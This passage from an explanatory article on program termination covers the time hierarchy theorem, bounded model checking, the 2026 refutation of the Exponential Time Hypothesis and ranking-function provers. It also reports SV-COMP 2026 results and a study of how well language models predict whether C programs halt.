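That proof is Turing's diagonal argument with a time limit. Suppose that, for a fixed number t, a program H always answers correctly whether a program halts within t steps when given its own text. Another program, q, calls H on its input, loops forever if H answers "yes" and halts at once if H answers "no". When q runs on its own text, "yes" is wrong because q then loops forever. "No" is also wrong if H returns it early enough for q to finish its other instructions within t steps. H must therefore take almost t steps on q.

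Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the *time hierarchy theorem*, in 1965. It states that machines can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. In particular, EXPTIME contains problems outside P. For Turing machines with several tapes, simulating a run of t steps takes at most about t log t steps, so plain simulation is close to the best possible general method.

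The theorem concerns the worst case, so other methods can still be faster than step-by-step simulation on some programs. For example, the simulators that skip ahead in busy beaver runs are far faster on the machines they suit. The argument also does not rule out a lookup table that is fast on every program shorter than itself.

### Bounded model checking

Running a program for t steps tests one input. *Bounded model checking*, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, covers all inputs at once for a limited number of steps. The tool *unrolls* the program by writing out k copies of its loop, translates them into a logical formula, and uses a *SAT solver* to check whether some input leads to a violation. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of finding true-or-false values for a formula's variables that make the formula true.

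Suppose the log cleaner collects the names of old files in a list with room for four names, in positions 0 to 3. The number of old files, n, is an input from 0 to 7.

1. Set i to 0.
2. While i is less than n, write a file name in position i and add 1 to i.

The specification is that the program never writes outside the list.

| Pass through the loop | Position written | Happens if | Inside the list |
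|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | n > 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | n > 1 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | n > 2 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | n > 3 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | n > 4 | no |

With k = 3, the formula asks for a value of n that makes one of the first three passes write outside the list. There is none, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable and the tool misses the bug. With k = 5, the formula includes the fifth pass. If the binary digits of n are a, b and c, so that n = 4a + 2b + c, the condition n > 4 becomes

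a and (b or c).

The solver may return a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which means n = 5. The programmer can run the program with five old files and watch it fail.

If no run can go beyond the unrolled passes, finding no violation in them proves that the program is safe. Suppose the programmer enlarges the list to eight positions and sets k = 7, and the solver finds no violation. The tool then checks whether any input keeps the loop going after seven passes, which would require n > 7. No such input exists, so the tool has proved that the program never writes outside the list and that it halts.

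For a loop that never ends, an unrolling is long enough if it reaches every configuration that the program can reach. Suppose a server writes to positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and so on forever, and only the position affects what it does next. After four passes it is back at position 0, so later passes only repeat what the tool has already checked. For a program with m bits of memory, 2^m − 1 steps are always enough, but the smallest sufficient number can be hard to find.

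### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

SAT is *NP-complete*. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a certificate, such as an input that triggers a bug, that a program can check in polynomial time. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP also has a polynomial-time algorithm.

3-SAT is the version of SAT in which a formula is a list of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

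In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

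2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The factor that multiplies n in the exponent tends to zero, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls very slowly. Leaving out the constant hidden in the O, the factor is 1 for n = 2^16, 1/2 for n = 2^256 and 1/16 for n = 2^65,536. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

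Practical solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* instead. They guess a variable's value and work out what follows. When they reach a contradiction, they add a condition that excludes the combination of guesses that caused it. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

The refutation does change the theory of checking programs. A machine that can read an arbitrary input bit at each of T steps has up to 2^T possible runs. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux which implies that, for large T, there is a faster way in the worst case to decide whether any of these runs ends in a violation than trying them all. The exponent in its running time is smaller than T by a factor that grows without limit, though again very slowly.

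This does not help with every program. The formula for a long unrolling can have 100,000 variables even if the program reads only 64 bits of input. Trying every input takes 2^64 runs, so a SAT algorithm is faster only if its exponent for 100,000 variables is below 64. Fortnow says the new algorithm likewise gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

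P versus NP is still open, as Fortnow wrote on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Even a proof that P equals NP might not help in practice, since the algorithm could be too slow to use. SAT solvers may also work well on the formulas people care about even if P and NP differ. The time hierarchy theorem does not rely on the hypothesis, so bounded halting with t in binary would remain exponentially hard even if P equalled NP.

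### What a timeout leaves open

The simplest way to use a time limit is to stop the program when the time is up. If the operating system stops the log cleaner after an hour, the owner knows every run ends, without knowing anything about the code. The timer must be outside the program so the program cannot switch it off. A limit on the number of tokens a language model may produce works the same way.

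A timeout does not show that the program finished its task. If the timeout stops a program after an hour, the owner knows only that the task needed more time, perhaps only another minute. Every run can end on time without the task ever getting done. For example, a file cleaner that starts at the top of the same list each night could spend the whole hour on one enormous file and never reach the second.

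Stopping a program at its time limit doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting a forbidden file in the first second. Stopping it can also cause damage, even if the program is correct. For example, a program that shortens a log by overwriting it may leave the file incomplete if interrupted.

Programmers can plan for interruptions. The cleaner can write the shortened log to a temporary file and swap it for the original in a single operation at the end, so an interruption leaves either the old version or the new one. Ethereum, a network that runs small programs called smart contracts, charges for each instruction in units of "gas". If a contract runs out of gas, the network undoes all the changes it made but keeps the fee. This works because the changes are all inside the network, and it would not work for a program that had already sent an email.

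Bounded model checking could in principle cover everything a program might do before its time limit. But at a billion steps per second, a program runs 3.6 × 10^12 steps in an hour, far too many to unroll one by one. A verifier instead needs a proof that covers all passes of a loop together.

### Almost all machines fall off the tape

The other way to make the halting question easier is to accept failure on a small share of programs. Researchers usually count programs rather than average their running times, because the champion's running time would dominate any average. The six-state champion runs for so long that dividing its running time by the number of six-state tables, about 6 × 10^16, makes no noticeable difference.

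*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of programs *generic* if its share of all programs up to a given size tends to 1 as the size grows, and *negligible* if the share tends to 0. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013; result first published in 2006) that a fast partial decider decides halting for almost all Turing machines of one common type. These machines have a tape that is infinite only to the right and start on its leftmost cell. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the run ends without counting as a halt.

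The partial decider runs an n-state machine for at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off before it enters any state a second time, the decider reports this, and otherwise it returns "don't know". It works for almost all machines for the following reasons:

- With many states to choose from, a random machine is unlikely to return to an earlier state within its first k steps, for any fixed k.
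- In a state it has not been in before, a random machine is equally likely to move left or right. Its head therefore follows a random walk, like a person who tosses a coin before each step.
- By a theorem of the mathematician George Pólya, such a walk eventually goes off the left end with probability 1.

The share of "don't know" answers falls slowly as the number of states grows. It is roughly 15% for machines with 1,000 states and 3% for machines with a million, estimated by combining the probabilities of returning to a state and of staying on the tape.

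### How the answer depends on the machine

The proof fails for the two-way tapes used in busy beaver research, because they have no end for the head to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov offer only the simple check there, which covers tables with no halting entry. In their notation, the share of such tables tends to 1/e², or about 13.5%.

In the notation used here for busy beavers, the same check settles about 61%. The figure differs only because the two notations count halting entries differently. Hamkins and Miasnikov let a halting entry also specify a symbol and a direction, so 4 of the 4(n + 1) possible entries halt, whereas only one of the 4n + 1 possible entries does here.

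The choice of programming language can distort the share of easy programs even more. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that if texts with syntax errors count as C++ programs that do nothing, almost every program is trivial. In Valmari's language SpaciousC++, a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Any C++ program can still be written in SpaciousC++ by adding enough spaces at the front, but a tester that only counts spaces correctly decides whether almost all programs halt.

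How long a program must run before we can conclude that it will never halt also depends on the model of computation. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* used a simple machine on which every program of up to 84 bits either halts within 100 instructions or runs forever. Six-state Turing machines take only 56 bits to describe, but some would outlast the universe before halting.

### Languages that waste no space

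To exclude languages like SpaciousC++, researchers consider *optimal* languages. A language is optimal if, compared with any other language, it never needs more than a constant number of extra bits to produce the same output. SpaciousC++ is not optimal because it doubles the length of programs. Ordinary C++ is not optimal either because, as Valmari points out, it cannot pack raw data densely enough. For example, a quotation mark inside a C++ string takes more than one character.

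In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) proved that, for optimal languages, every algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero. This is also true of algorithms that toss coins.

The proof uses the number of halting programs of at most n bits, which takes about n bits to describe and cannot be compressed much further. Suppose a tool A fails on at most one program in 2^d. We can then find the number as follows:

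1. Run A on all programs of at most n bits until it has answered for all but one in 2^d of them.
2. Count the "halts" answers. The result is wrong by at most about 2^(n−d).
3. Add a correction, which takes about n − d bits.

The description now takes n − d bits plus the length of A, apart from small terms. Since it cannot be much shorter than n bits, d cannot be much larger than the length of A.

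This bound is very weak for an actual tool. If A is 1,000 bytes long, the argument shows only that A fails on at least about one program in 2^8,000. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that there is a fixed share, the same for all tools, such that every tool fails on at least that share of programs at infinitely many lengths. However, their proof uses lengths whose binary digits begin with the tool's own text, so for a 1,000-byte tool the programs are around 2^8,000 bits long. Neither result rules out a tool that settles nearly every program of realistic length.

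The share of programs that halt does not approach a limit either as the maximum program length grows, even for a single optimal language. Bienvenu and colleagues show that any computable sequence of guesses at this share eventually stays at least a fixed distance from the true value. If the share approached a limit, a computable sequence of guesses that kept returning close to every number between 0 and 1 would come arbitrarily close to the share infinitely often, which contradicts their result.

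In 2015, Bienvenu and colleagues still listed as an open question whether some algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines with a two-way tape, when the machines are counted by their number of states.

### Do most programs stop quickly or never?

Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* appears to contradict these results. It proves that, for any chosen probability, one can compute a time T after which a program that is still running has less than that probability of halting. This would give the owner a principled timeout.

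However, Calude and Stay's probability is taken over both a random program and a random time, and they assume that the time has a computable distribution. Any such distribution gives very late times little weight, so late halts look improbable whatever the programs do.

Their example of a small machine shows the difference. The machine has eight three-bit programs, six of which halt, at steps 1, 1, 8, 14, 15 and 16. After step 5, six programs are still running and four of them will halt, so a randomly chosen one halts with probability 2/3, which is the probability a program's owner needs. If one of the next 1,000 steps is also chosen at random, the probability that the chosen program halts at exactly that step is 4/6,000, or 1 in 1,500.

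Calude and Stay also give an argument that does not assume a distribution. An N-bit program that halts very late must do so at a step number with a short description, because the program itself describes that number. Such numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but a busy beaver champion still halts at one of them.

Bienvenu and colleagues measure the wait by the share of programs that have not yet halted but eventually will. For this share to fall to about one in 2^k, the wait must be roughly as long as the longest run of any halting program whose length is k bits, give or take a number of bits that grows only logarithmically. Therefore, no computable time limit makes the share of programs that halt after it shrink to zero as programs get longer.

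Even where Calude and Stay's threshold applies, it is too large to reach in practice. It grows exponentially with the length of the program, and for a 3,484-bit program they cite, which tests Goldbach's conjecture, it is more than 2^6,968 steps. They also warn that the choice of machine can make the threshold almost meaningless, since someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program tests a famous conjecture.

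### Random programs and written programs

A person or an AI system writing a log cleaner does not choose the program's text at random. Hamkins and Miasnikov's partial decider returns "don't know" whenever a machine enters the same state twice before it halts or falls off the tape. Any loop that runs twice does this, so the negligible set on which their method fails includes practically every useful program.

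The negative results don't transfer to ordinary code either. A share of the programs that Bienvenu and colleagues count are hard, but those programs are arbitrary strings of bits. Programmers usually have a reason to expect their loops to end, and language models learn from such code. This should make typical code easier to verify than random code, but no theorem about random programs shows how much easier.

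The share of programs that a tool can settle also depends on how they are chosen. A tool that settles 99% of ordinary log cleaners may settle none of those from an attacker who looks for the remaining 1%. The same can happen without malice when an AI system generates code by trial and error. A sound tool is still safe to use in these cases, because it returns "don't know" instead of a wrong answer. Finding out how often it does so in practice requires running it on real code.

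## How termination provers work on real code

A *termination prover* is a partial decider for whether every run of an ordinary program ends. Most provers try to show, as a programmer would, that each pass through a loop uses up part of a finite supply.

### Quantities that cannot fall forever

A *ranking function* makes this reason precise. It gives each state of the program a value that falls on every pass through the loop and cannot fall forever. If the log cleaner has deleted i of the n files it has to delete, the number left, n − i, is a ranking function.

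A single number is not always enough. Take a loop with two whole numbers, x and y. While both are positive, the loop does one of two things, and the program does not fix which:

- P: lower x by 1 and set y to any whole number.
- Q: lower y by 1.

Each step lowers the pair (x, y) in dictionary order, which compares x first and y only if the x values are equal. For example, P can turn (2, 1) into (1, 1000), and Q then gives (1, 999). The pair cannot fall forever, because x can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls the loop can only do Q, which can lower y only finitely many times.

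The loop always ends, but its starting values don't limit how many passes it can take. From (2, 1), P can set y to any number N, and Q can then run N times. A ranking function with whole-number values would set a limit, since a value that starts at 50 can fall at most 50 times. This loop therefore has no such ranking function.

Turing used a ranking function of this kind in 1949 to check a program that computes factorials. He also gave a "less highbrow" version that combined the parts into a single whole number, which works because numbers on a real machine have a maximum. For example, if y can be at most 2^31 − 1, the number 2^31 × x + y decreases on every pass of the loop above.

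### Finding a ranking function by solving constraints

For simple loops, a program can calculate the ranking function. Suppose a loop adds 1 to i while i is less than n, and we look for a function of the form a × i + b × n + c. Whenever i < n, it must meet two conditions:

1. It falls by at least 1. Adding 1 to i changes it by a, so a must be −1 or less. We try a = −1.
2. It is at least 0. Since i is at most n − 1, the function is at least (b − 1) × n + 1 + c. This is never negative if b = 1 and c = 0.

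The result is n − i. Finding it is hard for a computer because the conditions must hold for infinitely many values of i and n. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, lets us replace these conditions with a finite list of linear inequalities in a, b, c and a few extra unknowns, which standard software solves quickly. In 2004, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko used the lemma in a method that always finds a linear ranking function for a loop without branches if one exists over the rational numbers.

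Some simple loops have no linear ranking function, which is a linear function of the variables that falls on every pass but never goes below some fixed limit. One such loop adds y to x and then lowers y by 1, as long as x is positive. Starting from x = 1 and y = 3, x takes the values 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1 and −3, and the loop ends. A linear function a × x + b × y + c changes by a × y − b on each pass. This change is negative for every y only if a is 0, but then the function depends only on y, which has no lower limit. Provers handle such loops in phases. In this loop, y falls until it is negative, and from then on x falls.

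### Different reasons for different paths

Larger programs have many paths through their loops, and one function that covers them all can be hard to find. Podelski and Rybalchenko's *transition invariants* allow a separate reason for each path. For the loop with P and Q, the termination proof would compare any two moments in a run, however far apart. If P happened in between, x is lower at the later moment, and if only Q happened, y is lower. The proof doesn't need to combine x and y into one order.

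The comparison must cover all pairs of moments, including those many steps apart. Suppose a loop alternately moves 1 from x to y and 1 from y to x. Each step lowers one of the two numbers, yet the loop runs forever. After two steps both numbers are back at their starting values, so neither has fallen.

The proof that the method works uses Ramsey's theorem. If a run went on forever, we could label each pair of moments in it "x fell" or "y fell". By the theorem, there is an infinite set of moments in which every pair has the same label. One number would then fall infinitely often along that set while staying positive, which is impossible.

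Terminator, a tool that Byron Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko described in 2006, builds such arguments automatically. It looks for a path around a loop that its list of ranking functions does not cover, finds a ranking function for that path, adds it to the list and repeats. They ran it on Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the computer, and reported that it could handle more than 20,000 lines of code. *Non-termination Witnesses and Their Validation* credits Podelski and Rybalchenko's work with making termination proofs practical.

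Ultimate Automizer, from the University of Freiburg, works with sets of infinite paths. In the loop with P and Q, a path is an endless sequence of these two letters:

1. The tool picks one path, say P repeated forever, and proves that no run can follow it, because x would fall forever.
2. It works out which other paths the same proof excludes. Q leaves x unchanged, so the proof covers every path with infinitely many Ps.
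3. It removes these paths and picks one of the rest. They all end in Q repeated forever, and y rules them out.

No paths are left, so the loop always ends. The tool represents each set of paths as a finite automaton, which lets it subtract one infinite set from another.

### Recursion and rewriting

Functions that call themselves can also run forever. The Ackermann function is a standard test:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
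- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1) if m > 0
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) if m and n are both positive

*Size-change termination*, which Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced in 2001, records only how the arguments of each call compare with those of the calling function. Here either m falls, or m stays the same and n falls. An endless chain of calls would make one of them fall forever, just as in the loop with P and Q. Because these rough comparisons give only finitely many cases, a program can always decide whether the argument works.

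The proof is two lines long, but no computer could finish calculating A(4, 2) from these rules. The value is 2^65,536 − 3, and calculating it this way means adding 1 at a time.

AProVE, from RWTH Aachen University, grew out of research on *term rewriting*, in which a computation replaces expressions according to rules. One rule for division (rounded up) is

div(x + 1, y + 1) → 1 + div(x − y, y + 1),

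where x − y counts as 0 if y is larger than x. The right side looks more complicated than the left, which defeats older methods that need the whole expression to shrink. Thomas Arts and Jürgen Giesl's *dependency pairs* compare the left side only with the new call on the right. The first argument goes from x + 1 to at most x, so an endless chain of calls is impossible. AProVE applies the idea to C and other languages by first translating programs into simpler systems of rules.

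### Proving that a run never ends

A failed search for a ranking function does not show that a program can run forever. For that, provers look for a *recurrent set*. Ádám and colleagues describe the usual method, which starts with a *lasso*, meaning a path to some point in the program followed by a path from that point back to itself. A recurrent set is a set of states at that point with two properties:

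- The first path can reach at least one state in the set.
- From every state in the set, the second path can lead back into the set.

Ádám and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs while i is positive and lowers i by 1 unless i is 5. If i starts at 7, it goes to 6, then 5, and stays there. The recurrent set contains only the state i = 5. For a loop that adds 1 to x while x is positive, the recurrent set contains all positive values of x, and the run never repeats a state.

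Many tools search only for repeated states, because this turns non-termination into a safety question. The tool adds code that saves the variables on one pass through the loop and compares them with their values on later passes. Any safety checker can then search for a run in which the saved and current values match. One of the partial deciders for small Turing machines detects loops in much the same way. The method gives no false alarms, but it misses runs such as the one in which x grows forever.

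### Safety and total correctness

To prove a safety property, provers look for an invariant. Take again the log cleaner with eight list positions and n at most 7, where i is the position it writes to next. Bounded model checking can prove that it never writes outside the list, but has to unroll all seven passes. The invariant "i is between 0 and n, and n is at most 7" proves the same claim without unrolling, in three steps:

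1. It is true at the start, when i = 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The loop runs only if i < n, so i + 1 is at most n, and n does not change.
3. It implies the claim, because the program writes only when i < n, so i is at most 6.

The simpler condition "i is at most 7" would fail at step 2 because, without the information about n, a pass could start at i = 7 and end at i = 8. Finding a condition strong enough that every pass preserves it is usually the hard part of a safety proof.

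Termination proofs need invariants too. A loop that subtracts d from x while x is positive ends only if d is positive, so the prover has to show that d stays positive.

A program is *totally correct* if it always stops with the right result. Suppose the log cleaner maintains the invariant "the first i files are gone, and i is at most n" and its loop ends when i reaches n. The invariant shows that all n files are gone if the loop ends, and the ranking function n − i shows that it does end.

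### Loops for which termination is decidable

For some classes of loop, a single algorithm can decide whether each loop in the class terminates. In 2004, Ashish Tiwari proved this for loops over the real numbers that have linear conditions and apply the same linear update on every pass. In 2006, Mark Braverman extended the result to the rational numbers, and to the integers for loops without added constants. In 2019, Mehran Hosseini, Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell extended the integer result to loops with added constants.

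Whether a loop terminates can depend on the type of number it uses. For example, suppose a loop replaces (x, y) with (y, x − y) while x and y are both positive. Starting from (8, 5), it gives (5, 3), (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), then stops. It terminates for all whole numbers, because each pass reduces x + y by y, which is at least 1. But if x and y are real numbers and x/y is exactly the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, each pass multiplies both by about 0.618 and the loop runs forever. Tiwari's method looks for directions like this one, which the update stretches or shrinks without reversing. No pair of whole numbers lies exactly in this direction, because the golden ratio is irrational.

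These results concern whether a loop ends from every starting point. Deciding whether the same kind of loop ends from one given starting point was still an open problem in 2019. Hosseini and colleagues avoided that problem because, to show that a loop can run forever, they needed only one starting point from which it does, and it could be any starting point.

A single branch in a loop is enough to make termination undecidable in general. Ben-Amram, Genaim and Masud proved in 2012 that no algorithm can decide termination for all loops over integers that choose between two linear updates.

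### The Collatz loop

The best-known loop with two updates is the one from the Collatz conjecture. While x is not 1, the loop halves x if x is even and replaces x with 3x + 1 if x is odd. Starting from 7, x peaks at 52 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. A termination prover that showed this loop ends for every positive x would prove the conjecture.

The number of steps left is an obvious candidate for the loop's ranking function. If the conjecture is true, this number is always finite and falls by 1 with each iteration. But proving that it is always finite is the same as proving the conjecture, so writing the function down doesn't help prove termination.

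The conjecture was still open at the start of December 2026, when theHigherGeometer suggested it as a candidate for the hardest open problem that is easy to explain. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematics, lists a partial result from September 2026, credited to Lech Mazur and checked in Lean. It proves that some fixed share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln n steps, which is about 144 steps for n near a million. Verifying termination would require a proof that covers every starting number.

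Computers have checked that the Collatz sequence reaches 1 from every starting number up to 2^68. A Collatz program that accepts only 64-bit numbers and calculates without overflow therefore always stops.

### When numbers overflow

Most programs store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. An unsigned 32-bit variable holds values from 0 to 2^32 − 1, and adding 1 to the largest gives 0. This wraparound can change whether a loop terminates.

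If the Collatz loop starts with x at 1,431,655,765, which is odd, its first step computes 3x + 1, which is exactly 2^32. With ideal whole numbers, the loop then halves x 32 times and stops at 1. In a 32-bit variable, 2^32 becomes 0, which is even, so the loop keeps halving 0 forever. If the programmer had written "while x is greater than 1", the loop would stop, but with x at 0 instead of 1.

Conversely, a loop that adds 1 to x while x is positive never ends with ideal whole numbers, but it stops if x is an unsigned 32-bit variable, because x eventually wraps round to 0. If x is signed, the C language does not define what happens on overflow, so compilers may assume that it never occurs. A prover that uses ideal numbers is therefore reliable for real code only if it also proves that no overflow happens.

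### Results from SV-COMP 2026

The yearly Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) runs automatic tools on a public collection of programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) covers the latest round. The main termination category had 2,146 C programs. According to SV-COMP (2026), 1,346 of them always end, and 800 have a run that never does. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

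A tool gets two points for correctly reporting that a program always ends and one for correctly reporting an endless run. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for reporting that a program always ends when it doesn't. These are the results of the three best tools, of which PROTON, from Tata Consultancy Services, came first:

| | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (maximum 3,734) | 3,368 | 2,616 | 2,077 |
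| Programs solved | 1,780 | 1,558 | 1,011 |
| Right answer, evidence unconfirmed | 162 | 5 | 42 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No accepted answer | 203 (9%) | 583 (27%) | 1,093 (51%) |

PROTON's wrong answer was a false alarm. None of the three tools certified a program as terminating when it can run forever, which is the most serious mistake for someone about to install code. Other tools did worse. Graves-CPA, which no team supported this year, scored −994, and only wrong answers can make a score negative.

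A tool with a low error rate in a competition can still be unsound. AProVE gave no wrong answers here, but *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) lists a faulty termination proof by AProVE in a string rewriting category of July's Termination Competition. A tool's method can be correct while its code has a bug.

### How far the competition checks the evidence

SV-COMP accepts a report of an endless run only if the tool also supplies a witness that a separate program, called a *validator*, confirms. In the format that Ádám and colleagues designed, the witness describes a path to the loop and at least one point that the run passes infinitely often. For the loop that gets stuck at 5, the witness records that i is 5 just before the loop and that the loop condition then holds again and again. The format leaves out recurrent sets, partly because there is no established way to describe sets of states that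 involve data structures in memory.

All 1,483 scored witnesses of this type counted as correct, so a validator that confirmed everything would have got full marks. The correct answers also came largely from a vote among the validators. Ultimate Automizer's validator confirmed 1,426 of the witnesses and a validator called Witch confirmed 1,298, and the competition counted no validator's answers as wrong. A set of 17 handwritten witnesses, nine of them invalid, is a better test. SV-COMP (2026) gives Witch 22 of 26 points on this set, and gives the validators of CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer scores below −40.

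The competition counted a report of termination as correct if it matched the expected answer, whether or not the tool had a proof or a confirmed witness. The format for termination witnesses is new, and the competition validated them only in a trial that did not affect the tools' scores. Two of the four validators in that trial scored below zero. A correct report of termination earns two points and a wrong one loses 32. This discourages blind guessing, but a tool that is more than 94% sure still gains points on average by reporting termination without a proof.

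The expected answers can also be wrong. *Resolve "Termination: incorrect verdict for some ldv-linux-3.4-simple benchmarks"* (Jonáš, 2024) proposed corrections for some Linux programs in the collection.

### From the benchmark to industrial code

Scores vary widely by program type. The last two rows of the table are from a separate category for software systems, so they are not among the 2,146 programs.

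| Type of program | Programs | Maximum score | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width arithmetic | 34 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 8 |
| Control flow | 281 | 501 | 441 | 393 | 400 |
| Data structures in memory | 201 | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Other | 1,630 | 2,544 | 2,184 | 1,910 | 1,287 |
| Linux device drivers | 215 | 257 | 37 | 201 | not entered |
| uthash, a hash table library | 32 | 64 | 54 | 0 | not entered |

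PROTON won the main category but scored only 37 of 257 points on the Linux drivers. Ultimate Automizer did well on the drivers but scored no points on uthash. A tool's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular company's code.

The main category also contains many programs that researchers wrote to illustrate a difficulty. The loop that gets stuck at 5, for example, is based on one of them and is nine lines long. Beyer and Strejček describe adding more industrial programs as a long-term goal, and uthash was added to the termination tasks only this year. Teams can also run their tools on the public programs and fix problems before the final evaluation, so the tools may do worse on code their developers have never seen.

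The results show that automatic termination proofs are now routine for many small and medium-sized C programs. PROTON needed about 45 seconds of processor time per solved program. These results are little evidence of how provers would perform on a million-line system, whose termination may depend on code spread over hundreds of files.

### What defeats the tools

**Data structures in memory.** A loop that follows a linked list item by item ends if the list has a last item, and runs forever if some item points back to an earlier one. The ranking function is the number of items left, but no variable holds this number. The prover has to show that the list contains no cycle and that no other part of the program creates one.

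**Concurrency.** When threads share memory, one can raise a counter that another is counting down. A thread may also wait for a signal from a second thread, which is sent only if the operating system runs that second thread. None of SV-COMP's four categories for concurrent programs covers termination.

**Library calls.** The log cleaner calls operating system functions to list and delete files. If the prover doesn't have their source code, it needs a description of what they do. It can prove almost nothing from a cautious description, such as "may change any variable and may never return", but an optimistic one makes the proof depend on unchecked assumptions.

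**Input from outside.** A program that reads lines until it finds an empty one runs forever if the sender never sends an empty line. It can also wait indefinitely for the next line, which Ádám and colleagues treat as a separate kind of non-termination. The log cleaner could also run forever if it looks for the next old file after each deletion, because another program could keep adding old files as fast as the cleaner deletes them. If the cleaner lists the files at the start and goes through that list once, n is fixed and n − i is again a ranking function.

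## Language models as judges and authors of termination proofs

A language model can read the log cleaner and predict that it always stops. Even if such predictions are nearly always right, the server's owner can check this one only by analysing the program again. If the model also writes a ranking function, a tool can test whether the function falls on every pass through the loop. If it does, the ranking function serves as a certificate, and the owner doesn't have to trust the model.

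### How well models predict termination

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About two thirds of these programs always end. The models could answer that a program always ends, that some run never ends, or that they could not tell. The paper scored answers by the competition's usual rules, under which one wrong "always ends" cancelled the points from 16 correct ones.

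Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. They either scored one answer picked at random, or picked ten and counted the verdict only if no two conflicted. Any conflict made the result "don't know", which scores zero.

| Model | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
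| CWM (Meta) | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum was 4,079 points. Among the competition's tools, PROTON scored 3,685, Ultimate Automizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third. The two models were not official entries and ran under different computing limits.

Voting removes random mistakes. If a model gave the wrong verdict on a program one time in ten, independently each time, all ten verdicts in a vote would be wrong once in ten billion votes. But if the model misreads the program the same way every time, all ten answers agree and the vote doesn't help. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) gives an example of a misreading that could easily recur. A loop ran until an outside function returned 1, and Mistral Large 3 answered that the loop would end because the function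 could return 1 at any point. But the function could also return 0 forever, and a program counts as terminating only if every run ends.

Scores fell as programs got longer. Programs that GPT-5 correctly called terminating averaged about 4,400 tokens (word fragments), while those it wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500. Length may not be the cause, since long programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops and recursion, but failed on 15% of one group of multithreaded programs.

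### Right answers with weak evidence

A model that reported an endless run also had to supply a witness describing it. Ultimate Automizer's validator confirmed the witnesses for only 41% of GPT-5's correct reports of endless runs, and the figure for Claude was about the same. GPT-5 made no formatting errors that could explain the low figure. The competition accepts a witness if any one of several validators confirms it, so 41% may slightly understate the share it would accept. For programs that always end, the models gave no evidence.

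Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of evidence, in which the model gives the exact condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever. For example, one program adds 1 to i while i is negative, but leaves i unchanged when it is −5. It runs forever exactly when i starts at −5 or below. On 40 short programs, Claude gave the right condition 87% of the time, compared with 80% for witnesses in the competition's format. On 40 programs with products and squares, it was right 77% of the time. However, the researchers scored these conditions against answers that people had worked out. Someone with a new program has no such answer and would still need a proof that the condition is right.

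The competition's programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming variables and functions did not lower the scores, which suggests that the models were not just recognising the text. However, in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models the complete rules of a small language and asked whether programs in it would run without an error. The models did especially badly when the rules swapped familiar meanings, for example by making the plus sign stand for subtraction, seemingly because they fell back on the usual meanings. Predictions may therefore be least reliable for the kind of code an attacker would write, which looks ordinary but behaves unusually.

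### Guess and check

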